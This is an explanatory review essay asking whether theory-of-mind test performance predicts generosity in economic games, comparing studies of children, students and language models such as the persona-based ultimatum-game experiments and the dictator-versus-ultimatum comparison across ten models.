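# Theory of mind and compassion in language models: do tests of perspective-taking predict generosity in games?

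## The tests, the games and the question

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, intend or feel, and to use this to predict what they will do. Premack and Woodruff coined the term in 1978, in an article on whether chimpanzees have this ability (Leslie, 1994). Developmental psychologists then built tests of it for children, and in the 2020s researchers began to give those tests to large language models. These models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Other researchers had the same models play the games that economists use to study generosity. The models often pass the tests and often split the money evenly in the games.

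It is an open question whether a system that can work out how another player feels will treat that player better. Much of the confusion about this comes from words with several meanings, such as "predicts".

### A false-belief story

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back. Where will she look for her marble?

The correct answer is the basket. Leslie (2000), who helped develop the test, points out that predicting this requires considering both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is, which became false when Ann moved the marble. A child who answers from her own knowledge of where the marble is will say "the box". Most non-autistic children answer correctly by age four, according to The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism*.

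Psychologists call this a false-belief task, and the Sally story is the version in which an object moves. In the other common version, a container holds something unexpected. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reproduces an example that an earlier study by Kosinski gave to a language model. Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. Kosinski gave the model unfinished sentences about the story and recorded which word it was likely to put next. In one, Sam opened the bag and looked in, so the right word was "popcorn". Another began with what she believes is in the bag, so the right word was "chocolate". Both sentences are needed because a model that merely copied the label would get the belief sentence right by accident.

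The correct answer depends on what the character has had a chance to learn. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) shows this by changing the story so that a friend Sam trusts has already told her that the bag contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label. The bag and the label are unchanged, but Sam now believes the bag contains popcorn.

Good versions of the test also include a control. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) pairs each false-belief story with one in which the second character moves a different object, so the first character's belief stays true. A test-taker who simply names the last place mentioned will fail both stories, while one who has trouble with beliefs will fail only the false-belief story.

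The same study used four further tests, all of them common in work on language models:

- **Faux pas.** Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. Did Lisa know that the curtains were new? The correct answer is no.
- **Hinting.** A character says something indirect, and the test-taker must state what she means and what she wants done. A friend who sits by a closed window and remarks that it is a bit hot would like somebody to open it.
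- **Irony.** A character says the opposite of what she means, and the test-taker must see that she does not believe her own words.
- **Strange stories.** These short scenes turn on lies, misdirection and misunderstanding. Some involve higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about beliefs: Ann knows that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket.

In runs from 2023, GPT-4 matched or beat the human participants on every test except faux pas, the one most concerned with another person's hurt. A reader who fully understands the curtain story realizes both that Lisa did not know and that Jill will feel insulted. Strachan and colleagues counted only the answer about what Lisa knew, because some human participants had got an earlier question "wrong" to avoid blaming the speaker. A test-taker could therefore earn full marks without noticing that Jill was upset.

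All these tests end with a question about a character in a story, and the answer has no consequences for the test-taker or anyone else.

### Three games with $10

In the **dictator game**, one player, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. The share given is called the allocation. A purely self-interested dictator keeps all $10, since the other player can neither punish nor reward the choice.

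In Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which pooled many dictator-game experiments, human participants gave away about 28% on average, or $2.83 out of $10. About 36% gave nothing, so the rest must have given roughly $4.40 on average. A model that gives $5 every time is therefore far above the average for all participants, but only a little above the average for those who gave something.

The 28% is a sound benchmark, though the game's rules and the stakes can affect how much people give. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one re-analysis of Engel's study, by Zhang and Ortmann (2014), which found his results robust with one exception. Some versions of the game also let the dictator take money from the other player. Engel had reported no significant effect of this option, but Zhang and Ortmann found one. Zinchenko, Savelo and Klucharev (2021), in *Role of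 the prefrontal cortex in prosocial and self-maximization motivations*, cite two meta-analyses in which people gave more when the stakes were lower.

In the **ultimatum game**, the first player proposes a division of the $10, and the second accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A second player who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, because $1 is better than $0. A self-interested proposer who expects this offers the smallest positive amount, which is $1 if the game is in whole dollars. In experiments, however, proposers offered about 40% on average and recipients rejected about 16% of offers, according to a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues.

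An offer of $4 in this game is hard to interpret. The proposer may want to be fair, or she may have guessed correctly that the other player would be insulted by $1 and reject it, which makes $4 the selfish choice. Making that guess takes theory of mind, so a player who is better at reading others could make larger offers in the ultimatum game without being more generous. The dictator game is therefore the cleaner measure of generosity. Zinchenko and colleagues describe choices in the dictator game as reflecting social preferences, free of strategic considerations.

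In the **public goods game**, each player decides how much of her own money to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all players, whether they paid or not. Suppose there are four players with $10 each and the pot doubles. If everyone pays in everything, each player leaves with $20. If nobody pays, each leaves with $10. If one player keeps her $10 while the other three pay in full, their $30 doubles to $60 and everyone gets $15, so she leaves with $25 and the others with $15.

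With *n* players and a multiplier *m*, each dollar paid in returns *m*/*n* dollars to the person who paid it, here 50 cents. If *m* is greater than 1 but smaller than *n*, the group as a whole does best when everyone pays in everything, but a purely self-interested player in a single round pays nothing, whatever she expects the others to do. Over repeated rounds, a selfish player may pay in to keep the others paying.

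### Understanding, feeling, caring and giving

Suppose a woman at a station ticket barrier is emptying her bag, close to tears, while her train is at the platform. Theory of mind is the ability that lets a bystander recognize that she thinks her ticket is in the bag and is afraid of missing the train. He uses that ability in perspective-taking, when he deliberately considers the situation from her side.

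Her panic may also make him tense. This is affective empathy. *What is Compassion and How Can We Measure it?* (Strauss, Lever Taylor and colleagues, 2016) adopts a definition of it as being affected by another's emotions and sharing them, and contrasts it with cognitive empathy, an intellectual understanding of another person's emotions and perspective. Cognitive empathy is hard to tell apart from theory of mind applied to feelings. When an article about language models uses the word "empathy" alone, it is worth checking which of the two was measured.

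Compassion adds a motive, because the bystander recognises that she is suffering and wants to relieve it. Buying her a ticket is prosocial behaviour, meaning an action that benefits someone else, whatever the motive. It would still count if he bought the ticket because she was holding up the queue.

Each of these can occur without the others. A pickpocket at the same barrier may understand the woman's state of mind as well as the bystander does and use that knowledge to steal from her. A passenger who shares her panic too strongly may walk away to escape it.

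Compassion has the most parts. Strauss and colleagues went through the existing definitions, from psychology and from Buddhist thought, and combined them into five elements:

1. recognising suffering;
2. understanding that suffering is universal in human experience;
3. feeling empathy for the person who suffers and connecting with the distress;
4. tolerating the uncomfortable feelings that this arouses, such as distress, anger or fear, so as to stay open to the person;
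5. acting, or being motivated to act, to relieve the suffering.

*Mind full of kindness*, a paper on mindfulness and compassion, classifies the first two elements as cognitive, the next two as affective and the last as motivational. Theory of mind belongs with the cognitive elements, mainly the first.

Gu, Cavanagh and colleagues (2017) tested the definition in *An empirical examination of the factor structure of compassion*. They gave 206 students 80 questionnaire items about compassion, looked at which answers went together, and checked the pattern in a second group of students. They found preliminary support for five separate factors, but the "tolerating" factor was problematic, and they suggest it may not be a core part of compassion. The fifth element, the wish to relieve suffering, has a stronger claim to be a core part, since Strauss and colleagues treat it as the main difference between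 compassion and empathy.

They also distinguish compassion from related concepts. People can empathise with someone's joy, but compassion responds only to suffering. Remembering a birthday is kind but not compassionate, and a "tough love" approach may be compassionate even if it isn't kind in the moment. Altruistic acts can have many motives. These distinctions affect measurement. One of the nine questionnaires in the review asked only about practical acts, such as giving financial help or free time, and Strauss and colleagues judged that it captured one of the five elements. A dictator-game allocation likewise records only an act.

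A researcher can at least ask people what they felt. A language model will also answer that question, but its answer is more text that nobody can check against a feeling. For models, then, "compassion" can only refer to behaviour that would indicate compassion in a person.

### What "predicts" can mean

The claim that theory of mind predicts generosity in language models may mean that **models with higher test scores give more**. A researcher could check this by giving a few dozen models both the tests and the dictator game, then seeing whether the higher scorers give more. The sample size is the number of models, so a thousand games played by a single model still provide only one data point. Direct evidence of this kind, with both measures taken on the same models, is scarce. Even a strong correlation would not establish the reason for it, since newer models may have improved at the tests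 and changed their giving for unrelated reasons. If every model gives exactly $5, there are no differences in giving for test scores to predict.

The claim might instead be that **the same model gives more when a prompt tells it to take the other player's perspective**. To test this, a researcher can run the dictator game many times with one model, adding an instruction to imagine the recipient's situation in half of the runs and a neutral instruction of similar length in the rest, and then compare the average allocations. Any reliable difference is an effect of the instruction, but it doesn't show that perspective-taking ability has an effect, because the model's ability is the same in both halves. The model might also treat the instruction as a hint that the user wants it to be generous.

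The strongest reading is the causal one, that **changing a model's theory-of-mind ability changes how much it gives**. To test this, a researcher has to intervene on the ability, for instance by training the model further on theory-of-mind problems or disabling the internal parts it uses to solve them, and measure allocations before and after. She also has to show that the test scores changed and that little else did. If the extra training made the model more agreeable in general, a rise in giving would not show that theory of mind was the cause.

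Zinchenko and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on people, though they tested a different mechanism. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. According to some theories this region restrains generous impulses, and according to others it restrains selfish ones. A control group received the same pulses over a visual area. In a dictator game with sums of 7 to 17 units, the first group gave 4.99 units on average and the control group 4.63, a small but statistically significant difference. In a second game, where the player's own share was fixed and only the other person's varied, the two groups did not differ significantly. The money and the rules were the same for both groups, so the difference in the dictator game can be attributed to the intervention. A correlation between brain scans and giving could not have shown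 causation, and neither can a correlation between test scores and giving in models.

There are three competing views of what such studies would find in language models. One is that understanding others leads to generosity, so a model that works out what the other player wants and feels will give more. Another is that understanding and caring are separate, so a model can understand the recipient perfectly and still keep the $10 or give it all away, depending on what its training and instructions favour. The third is that allocations repeat what people have written, because models have learned from a great deal of text about fairness and these very games, and that text makes an even split a likely continuation.

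## The case that perspective-taking makes a model more generous

To help someone, a person has to see what they need. Brazzelli, Pepe and Grazzani (2022), in *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood*, apply this argument to young children. To help, a child must recognise that another person has a problem and understand how to solve it, so helping depends at least in part on working out what others feel, want and intend. Psychologists who hold this view also expect children who understand other minds better to be more motivated to help.

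In their experiment's tasks, the experimenter never asks for anything, so a child may have to work out what she needs. In one task, she walks a small toy across a table, drops it over the far edge and reaches for it. In another, she and the child each have a container, the child's full of coloured pencils and hers empty, and she makes a sad face and holds out her hand. In a third, she bangs her knee and rubs it. A toddler who doesn't realise she is reaching because she wants the toy back will leave it on the floor, even if he is kind.

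These tasks cover helping, sharing and comforting. According to *A construct divided*, a paper on early prosocial development, these are distinct kinds of behaviour, and each makes different demands on a child's understanding of other people. The dictator game is a sharing task, and any model that can follow its rules can probably work out that the recipient would like more money. Recognising distress that someone hides in a conversation is much harder.

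The argument therefore works best for a model whose training already makes it tend to help, and which lacks only information about what the other person needs. A prompt to consider the other player's perspective could supply that information, although there is little to learn about the other player's needs in a $10 split.

### The evidence from children

Imuta, Henry and colleagues, in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, pooled 76 studies covering 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Children with better theory of mind behaved more prosocially, with a correlation of 0.19 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

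That correlation is real but small. Its square, about 3.6%, is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 children who are above average in theory of mind will also be above average in prosocial behaviour, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

Brazzelli and colleagues report that the link was somewhat stronger in girls, in children aged six and over, and for cooperative behaviour. The correlation for cooperative behaviour was 0.24, which accounts for less than 6% of the variation. Some individual studies find no link or a negative one.

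Theory of mind and prosocial behaviour could also be correlated because something else, such as language ability, improves both. Brazzelli and colleagues tried to separate these influences in 127 Italian toddlers aged two to three. Emotion knowledge, theory of mind and language ability each explained some of the variation in prosocial behaviour that the other two did not. This makes it less likely that language ability alone explains the correlation, but the researchers tested each child at only one age, so they could not show which ability came first.

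The study closest to the question about models used a dictator game. Wang, Auyeung and colleagues (2022), in *Empathy, Theory of Mind, and Prosocial Behaviors in Autistic Children*, gave stickers to 96 autistic children in Guangzhou, aged 6 to 12, and let each decide how many to share with an anonymous child of the same age and sex. Each child played once, and the experimenter left the room so that nobody was watching. The children also took three theory-of-mind tests, including the story about Sally's marble, and a quarter of them passed all three.

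After adjusting for age, IQ and several other factors, Wang and colleagues found that the children who passed shared about one sticker more than those who didn't. That is a large difference, since the whole group shared 1.7 stickers on average, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.89). This result is the best support here for the view that understanding others leads to generosity, because the children had nothing to gain by sharing in this game.

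However, scores on the same tests had no clear relationship with parents' ratings of how prosocial their children were. Those ratings were associated with affective empathy (sharing another person's feelings), which had no clear relationship with the number of stickers the children shared. Whether theory of mind appeared to matter therefore depended on how the researchers measured prosocial behaviour.

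### A bargaining game with greedy, fair and selfless players

Researchers can directly ask a language model to take someone else's perspective. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, using an ultimatum game over $10. The game lasts up to five rounds. If the responder rejects an offer, the proposer makes another, and both players get nothing only if they have no deal after the last round.

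Each player received a persona prompt that made it greedy, fair or selfless, which gives nine pairings of proposer and responder. The proposer's instructions also said that its goal was to maximise its share of the money, even when its persona was selfless. Before each move, the players followed one of five reasoning conditions:

- **No reasoning.** The model made its move directly.
- **Chain of thought.** The prompt asked it to think step by step.
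- **Zero-order.** The model described its own beliefs, desires and intentions.
- **First-order.** The model described the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions.
- **Combined.** The model described both its own state of mind and the other player's.

The first-order condition is the purest form of perspective-taking on this list. Yadav and colleagues tested six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1). They ran ten games for each pairing and condition, or 450 games per model and 2,700 in total.

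The researchers conclude that theory-of-mind reasoning brings models closer to human norms. The study's main measure, the deviation score, is the distance between what a player did and a norm they set for its persona, drawing on earlier work with people. A greedy proposer should open by keeping at least 70% of the pot, a fair one exactly 50% and a selfless one at most 30%. A lower score means a closer match to the persona's norm, which doesn't necessarily mean the model became more generous.

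| Proposer's persona | Norm for its own share | Score if it keeps $5 | Score if it keeps $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $7 or more | 2 | 0 |
| Fair | $5 | 0 | 3 |
| Selfless | $3 or less | 2 | 5 |

The deviation score measures how well a model plays its role, so a more generous offer can make the score worse. If a prompt persuades a greedy proposer to offer $5 instead of $3, the responder stands to gain $2, but the deviation score worsens from 0 to 2. A prompt that made greedy players greedier and selfless players more selfless could improve the average score without changing the average gift.

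### What the perspective prompts changed

Even as a measure of role-playing, the results for proposers show little benefit from perspective-taking. Yadav and colleagues used chain of thought as the baseline. Compared with it, the first-order prompt, which asks a model to think about the other player, lowered proposers' deviation from the norm by 0.164, or about 16 cents on a $10 pot. Using no reasoning lowered it by 0.140, so the prompt brought opening offers about 2 cents closer to the norm than no reasoning did. All four alternatives did better than chain of thought, so the more likely explanation is that step-by-step reasoning made proposers slightly worse at following their personas.

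The personas mattered far more. Greedy proposers deviated from their norm by 0.62 more than fair proposers did from theirs, and selfless proposers deviated by 0.58 more.

The small effects also rest on less evidence than ten independent games would provide, because ten games with the same model, personas and prompt tend to come out alike. Yadav and colleagues checked for this with a mixed-effects model, which allows for similarity within each group of ten. Of the eight reasoning effects that had been statistically significant across proposals, acceptances and rejections, seven lost significance. The researchers acknowledge that persona is a much larger and more robust influence than reasoning method.

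Only the first-order prompt for proposers still had a significant effect, with weaker evidence than before and only in comparison with chain of thought. In this stricter analysis, the 14-cent advantage of no reasoning over chain of thought is no longer significant, so the 2-cent gap between first-order prompting and no reasoning is far too small to mean anything. The first-order effect also shrank to 0.071 and lost significance when the researchers changed the norm to accept any proposal in which a fair proposer kept between 30% and 70%. The effect of no reasoning stayed significant at 0.107.

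Perspective-taking looks more useful for responders. With the combined prompt, they accepted splits about 50 cents closer to the norm than with no reasoning. Neither condition differs significantly from chain of thought in the mixed-effects model, but the two differ more from each other, and that difference may well be real. Even then, it wouldn't show that responders became more generous, because a greedy responder improves its score by holding out for $6.

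Three co-authors also read 162 samples of the models' theory-of-mind reasoning and judged whether it fitted the persona and the move that followed. The first-order samples were the least consistent, although the raters often disagreed about whether the reasoning fitted the persona. The first-order condition also had the best score for proposers, which makes it harder to argue that the reasoning was responsible for that score. In a chain-of-thought game, Llama 3.1 played a selfless proposer and concluded that it should split the money evenly, but then proposed to keep $8.

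The October 2026 revision of the paper reports payouts from a smaller run with four newer models. As a greedy proposer facing a selfless responder, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave away 15% of the pot with no reasoning and 45% with the combined prompt, which had it consider both players' minds. As a selfless proposer facing a fair responder, it gave away 83% with no reasoning and 64% with the combined prompt. The combined prompt moved both outcomes towards an even split, making the greedy player more generous and the selfless player less so, so only the first result seems to support the view that perspective-taking produces generosity. Each figure rests on ten games, and the smallest of the four models, GPT-5.4 nano, did not follow the same pattern.

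As a greedy proposer, Claude Opus 4.8 ended with an even split against fair and greedy responders but kept about 90% against selfless ones. Yadav and colleagues treat the even splits as a failure to stay greedy and suggest that training for cooperation may hold models back from extreme roles. But their table suggests more simply that this model gave in to pressure. Its opening offers had a deviation of zero, so it began by demanding at least $7, and the games lasted about five rounds. A generous player would have had no reason to wait, but the model gave up half the money only when the deadline was close and the responder had kept refusing.

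### Why self-interest can recommend offering $4

A $4 offer in an ultimatum game could show other-regarding generosity, where the player gives because it values what the other person gets, or strategic generosity, where the player gives because it benefits from giving.

Suppose a proposer has $10 to divide in a single round, and the responder accepts an offer of $1 only 20% of the time but always accepts $4. Offering $1 earns the proposer $9 if the responder accepts, or 0.2 × $9 = $1.80 on average. Offering $4 earns $6 every time. A completely selfish proposer who knows this will offer $4 rather than $1.

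An equally selfish proposer who is bad at reading people might believe that the responder will accept any positive amount. He offers $1 and expects to earn $9. If somebody explains to him that people resent low offers, he will raise his offer to $4 because his theory of mind has improved, though he cares about the responder no more than before.

In the ultimatum game, if *p(x)* is the probability that the responder accepts an offer of *x* dollars out of $10, the proposer's expected earnings are *p(x)* × (10 − *x*). Theory of mind helps the proposer estimate *p(x)*. In the dictator game the recipient cannot refuse, so *p(x)* is 1 for every offer and the expected earnings are 10 − *x*, which is highest when *x* is zero. A player who offers $4 in the ultimatum game to maximize expected earnings would therefore give nothing in the dictator game.

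A selfish proposer's best offer depends on how likely the responder is to accept a low one and on the number of rounds. If the responder had more than a two-thirds chance of accepting $1, offering $1 would earn more than $6 on average and would beat the safe offer of $4. In the five-round game that Yadav and colleagues used, a proposer whose early offer is rejected loses only one round, so a selfish player can start low and raise the offer later, much as Claude Opus 4.8 did.

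To separate the two motives, a researcher can have the same player take part in both games. The ultimatum offer minus the dictator allocation is a rough measure of strategic generosity. Strategy doesn't explain what the player gives as a dictator, which may come from concern for the recipient or from a habit of splitting things evenly. On average, people give something as dictators and offer more in the ultimatum game, so their ultimatum offers seem to be only partly strategic.

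### The same models in both games

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, made this comparison with ten models. They took their instructions for the ultimatum game from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in northeast India, where low wages let the researchers offer very large stakes. The sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local pay. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and adapted the wording for the dictator game. Each model made 3,000 decisions across the two games, five stakes and two levels of existing wealth.

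The table gives each model's average over the five stakes, calculated from the means that Polachek and colleagues report.

| Model | Given in the dictator game | Offered in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
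| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

(The identifier listed for "Opus 4.1" is that of Opus 4.5, so the label may be wrong.)

Only the top five models offered more when the other player could refuse, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite at the highest stake. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five don't understand the strategic difference between the games. They may be right, but the instructions could also explain the result. In both versions, the proposer reads that the lowest offer earns the most money, and the ultimatum version also includes a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. A model that believed this argument would offer very little in the ultimatum game. So GPT-4 might give 49% as a dictator and 22% as a proposer because it followed the text, regardless of what it could infer about responders.

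On either explanation, the table gives little support to the view that understanding leads to generosity. The five models that behaved strategically gave an average of 15% in the dictator game, while the other five gave about 35%. I would not read much into the size of that difference, because a model that gives little as a dictator has more room to raise its offer as a proposer, and so is more likely to be classed as strategic.

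The comparison with people also needs care, because Andersen's human proposers offered 19% on average, about half of what people usually offer in this game. They were playing for unusually high stakes, and Andersen and colleagues deliberately worded the instructions to draw out low offers. Four models were more generous than these proposers at every stake, two (DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were less generous at every stake, and the other four varied. Andersen and colleagues did not run a dictator game, so there is no human figure for the gap between the two games under the same instructions.

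Varying the stakes also tests whether a proposer is thinking about the responder. Rejecting a 10% offer costs the responder 2 rupees when the pot is 20, but 2,000 rupees when the pot is 20,000. A selfish proposer who sees this can safely offer a smaller share of a larger pot. The human proposers' average offer fell from 24% at the lowest stake to 12% at 20,000 rupees, although only 24 of them played for that much.

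Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its offers steadily, from an already low 6% to nothing. Most of the others' offers rose and fell. Opus 4.1 offered 23% of 20 rupees, 37% of 200 and 8% of 2,000. Results in the dictator game were no more consistent. GPT-5.1 gave away 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000, which is hard to explain by concern for the recipient. The wording of the prompt also had large effects. Repeating the instruction to respond as a human raised Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers by an estimated 30 percentage points.

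DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one ultimatum game over 20 rupees, it wrote at length about how the responder might feel, noting that an offer of 1 or 2 rupees might be insulting and that people often reject offers below 20%, and then offered 5. Its most common offer across the experiment was 1 rupee, but it often offered more, and Polachek and colleagues found that its reasoning explicitly addressed how little it could offer without being refused. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, the same model almost always gave nothing.

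## The case that understanding others and caring about them are separate

DeepSeek-R1's behaviour in the two games is consistent with the view that theory of mind only supplies information, which players use according to their goals. The bystander and the pickpocket at the ticket barrier likewise understood the woman equally well but had different goals.

A formula keeps the two ingredients apart. Suppose a dictator gives away *x* of his $10 and chooses *x* to make this total as large as possible:

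(10 − *x*) + *w* × *b*(*x*)

The first part is the money he keeps. In the second part, *b*(*x*) is what he believes *x* dollars are worth to the recipient, and *w* is how much he cares about her. Better theory of mind makes his estimate of *b*(*x*) more accurate. If *w* is zero, he keeps the whole $10 however accurate the estimate is. If *w* is 0.5 and he realises that she is hungry, so that a dollar is worth three times as much to her as to him, each dollar he gives takes 1 from the first part and adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the second, so he gives. If he discovers that she is as comfortable as he is, a dollar adds only 0.5 to the second part, so he keeps it. If she is a rival he wants to see lose, *w* is negative, and knowing what she wants helps him to withhold it.

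People who hold this view can therefore accept that theory of mind and generosity are correlated in some groups. They expect the correlation to vanish or reverse in others, depending on what the players want and what the situation rewards. Those who think that understanding leads to generosity reply that *w* can change, because noticing that someone is hungry may itself make a person care more.

### Students who predicted one another's choices

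Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2014), in *In Others' Shoes*, tested 120 students at a German university and analysed the results of 116. The students chose how much to give in a dictator game, how much to offer in an ultimatum game, and the lowest offer they would accept as a responder. The pot was 90 units in steps of 10, so nobody could split it evenly. The students then predicted what the others had done in each role, and earned more money for more accurate predictions. They also filled in a questionnaire about empathy and perspective-taking. Finally, they looked at photographs of faces, named the emotion in each and rated how strongly they felt with the person.

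On average, the students gave 25% of the pot as dictators and offered 40% as proposers. Empathy was not significantly related to either amount. Students who described themselves as good at seeing other people's side gave slightly more as dictators, but the evidence for this was weak (significant only at the 10% level, in two of three analyses). Skill at naming emotions had no detectable link with giving. Together, all these measures and the students' attitude to risk explained about 5% of the variation in dictator gifts.

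The prediction task comes closer to what a player needs in a game. Artinger and colleagues divided the students into a fair half, who gave more than the average as dictators, and a selfish half, who gave less. The fair students predicted other people's dictator gifts more accurately, scoring 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.95 for the selfish students. This supports the view that understanding and generosity go together, but the fair students may simply have assumed that everyone was like them. The most common choice in both games was to give 40 of the 90 units, so a fair student who assumed this would have predicted well without any insight into other people.

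When the students predicted the lowest offer that responders would accept, the selfish half and the fair half both scored 1.05. The researchers then calculated how much each student's ultimatum offer would earn on average, given everyone else's limits. Among the selfish students, a prediction score 0.1 higher went with about 2.7 more units of expected earnings, but accuracy and earnings had no significant relationship among the fair students. The selfish students who understood responders well seem to have used that knowledge to make money. The researchers didn't manipulate the students' accuracy, so the link might have another cause, although it remained after adjusting for attitude to risk and demographic differences.

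Students' scores on the questionnaire and the photographs, both established measures of theory of mind, had no relationship with how accurately they predicted each other's choices about what to do with 90 units.

### Children who share less, more or the same

Cowell, Samek and colleagues (2015), in *The Curious Relation between Theory of Mind and Sharing*, gave six stickers to each of 98 preschoolers from the Chicago area. The experimenter explained that another child would not get to play, then turned around while the preschooler decided how many stickers to pass on. Children who correctly predicted where a puppet would look for its ball gave an average of 1.59 stickers, compared with 2.8 among those who got the puppet's belief wrong.

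The difference was large and remained after adjusting for age, but judging by the averages, only about one child in five passed the test, so the lower figure comes from roughly 20 children. Cowell and colleagues suggest that the children who passed understood that they could keep the stickers without consequences. The children who failed may instead have had weaker language skills and given stickers away because they misunderstood the game. The experimenters tried to rule this out by having each child point to the bag for home and the bag for the other child, and repeating the instructions after a wrong answer.

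In a very similar game, Wang and colleagues found that autistic children who had passed the theory-of-mind tests shared about one more sticker than those who had not. The children in this study were older than those in the other and had to pass three tests instead of one. Still, understanding alone does not easily explain why children who passed shared more in one study and less in the other. If understanding and caring are separate, the two groups of passers had different goals, but neither study measured how much the children cared about the recipient.

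Burkart and Rueth (2013), in *Preschool Children Fail Primate Prosocial Game Because of Attentional Task Demands*, found no link between children's theory of mind and their helpfulness. They put pairs of children aged two to five in neighbouring playpens at day-care centres in Zurich. One child could pull a tray that brought a snack within the other's reach. In the first version, the child who pulled got nothing, so helping took a little effort for no reward. Children pulled the tray 30 percentage points more often when a partner was there than when the other playpen was empty. Their helpfulness had a correlation of −0.03 with their scores on four theory-of-mind tasks. In the second version, where the child who pulled also got a snack, the correlation was −0.10.

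The calculation included only 24 children, and an experiment of that size would usually fail to detect a true correlation of 0.19, the average in Imuta and colleagues' meta-analysis. Only two of the 30 children who took the tasks passed the false-belief task, so the result also provides little evidence about the ability that Cowell and colleagues tested.

These studies may disagree partly because they use different games. According to *Merit overrules theory of mind when young children share resources with others*, ultimatum-game studies tend to find that children with better theory of mind share more equally, while dictator-game studies find no link, a partial one or a negative one. Strategic generosity would produce this pattern, because only in the ultimatum game can the recipient reject the offer.

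A partner's recent behaviour also affects generosity. Schug, Takagishi and colleagues (2016), in *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity*, had preschoolers play an ultimatum game face to face and then a dictator game. Children who had passed a false-belief task were more likely to be generous in the dictator game if their partner had just made them a fair offer. Strategy doesn't explain this, since they had nothing more to gain by being generous, but they may have been repaying a kindness that other children had not recognised.

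Perspective-taking can also make a child less generous. *Is Distributional Justice Equivalent to Prosocial Sharing in Children's Cognition?* cites an experiment in which researchers prompted children to think about a recipient's goals in a competitive situation. The children then gave fewer resources to their competitors. This corresponds to a negative *w*, and the experiment's prompt is similar in form to those that researchers give language models.

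### A link that reverses in adolescence

In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, Hao and Liu (2016) gave the same tests to 204 people in Beijing, from primary-school children to adults in their sixties. The participants read five strange stories, about a lie, a white lie, a double bluff, irony and persuasion, and explained why a character had said what she said. Afterwards the experimenter told them that another participant was unavailable and asked whether they would answer some of that person's ten survey questions, which would take time but no money.

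Among the 48 children, who were about nine, those who understood the persuasion story better were more likely to help, and those who understood the double bluff better answered more questions (both correlations were 0.33). The correlations between their total scores and helping were smaller and not significant. Among the 45 adolescents, who were about 14, those with higher scores answered fewer questions. The correlation was −0.38 for total scores and −0.55 for the white-lie story. Neither younger nor older adults showed a significant relationship.

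Hao and Liu calculated 12 correlations with helping in each of four age groups, 48 in all, without correcting for the number of tests. Five were significant, whereas about two would be expected by chance if there were no real correlations. The two positive results in children could easily be due to chance. The white-lie result in adolescents is much stronger and would survive a strict correction, so the negative link deserves more confidence than the positive one.

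The researchers' explanation is that children become popular by being kind, while some kinds of antisocial behaviour are linked to popularity in adolescence. A 14-year-old who reads her classmates well would then learn that being helpful does little to make her popular. The study did not measure popularity, so this explanation is a guess, but it shows how the same ability could lead to different behaviour at different ages.

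### People who understand others and harm them

Hao and Liu also cite Happé and Frith, who studied children with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression, lying and rule-breaking. These children passed standard false-belief tasks, but raters described their behaviour as significantly antisocial. Happé and Frith's work led to a distinction between "nice" and "nasty" theory of mind, since deceiving or bullying someone also requires understanding what that person believes.

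The usual adult example is psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include callousness and severe antisocial behaviour. In a 2004 review of empathy research, Decety and Jackson describe people with psychopathy as able to infer others' mental states but lacking the emotional response that would make them care.

Such cases show that theory of mind is not enough to make a person kind, but not whether it contributes to kindness in people whose emotional responses are intact. False-belief tasks are also easy for most people over the age of five, and a child can pass one without being especially good at understanding other people.

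Manipulators who score above average on theory of mind would be better evidence, but Artinger and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people high in Machiavellianism, the tendency to use others for one's own ends, scored low. However, participants in those studies weren't paid for correct answers, and in one study the Machiavellian participants seem to have made little effort. The prediction task in Artinger's own experiment is valuable because students were paid for correct predictions, and selfish students predicted responders' limits as well as fair students did.

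### Training compassion and training perspective-taking

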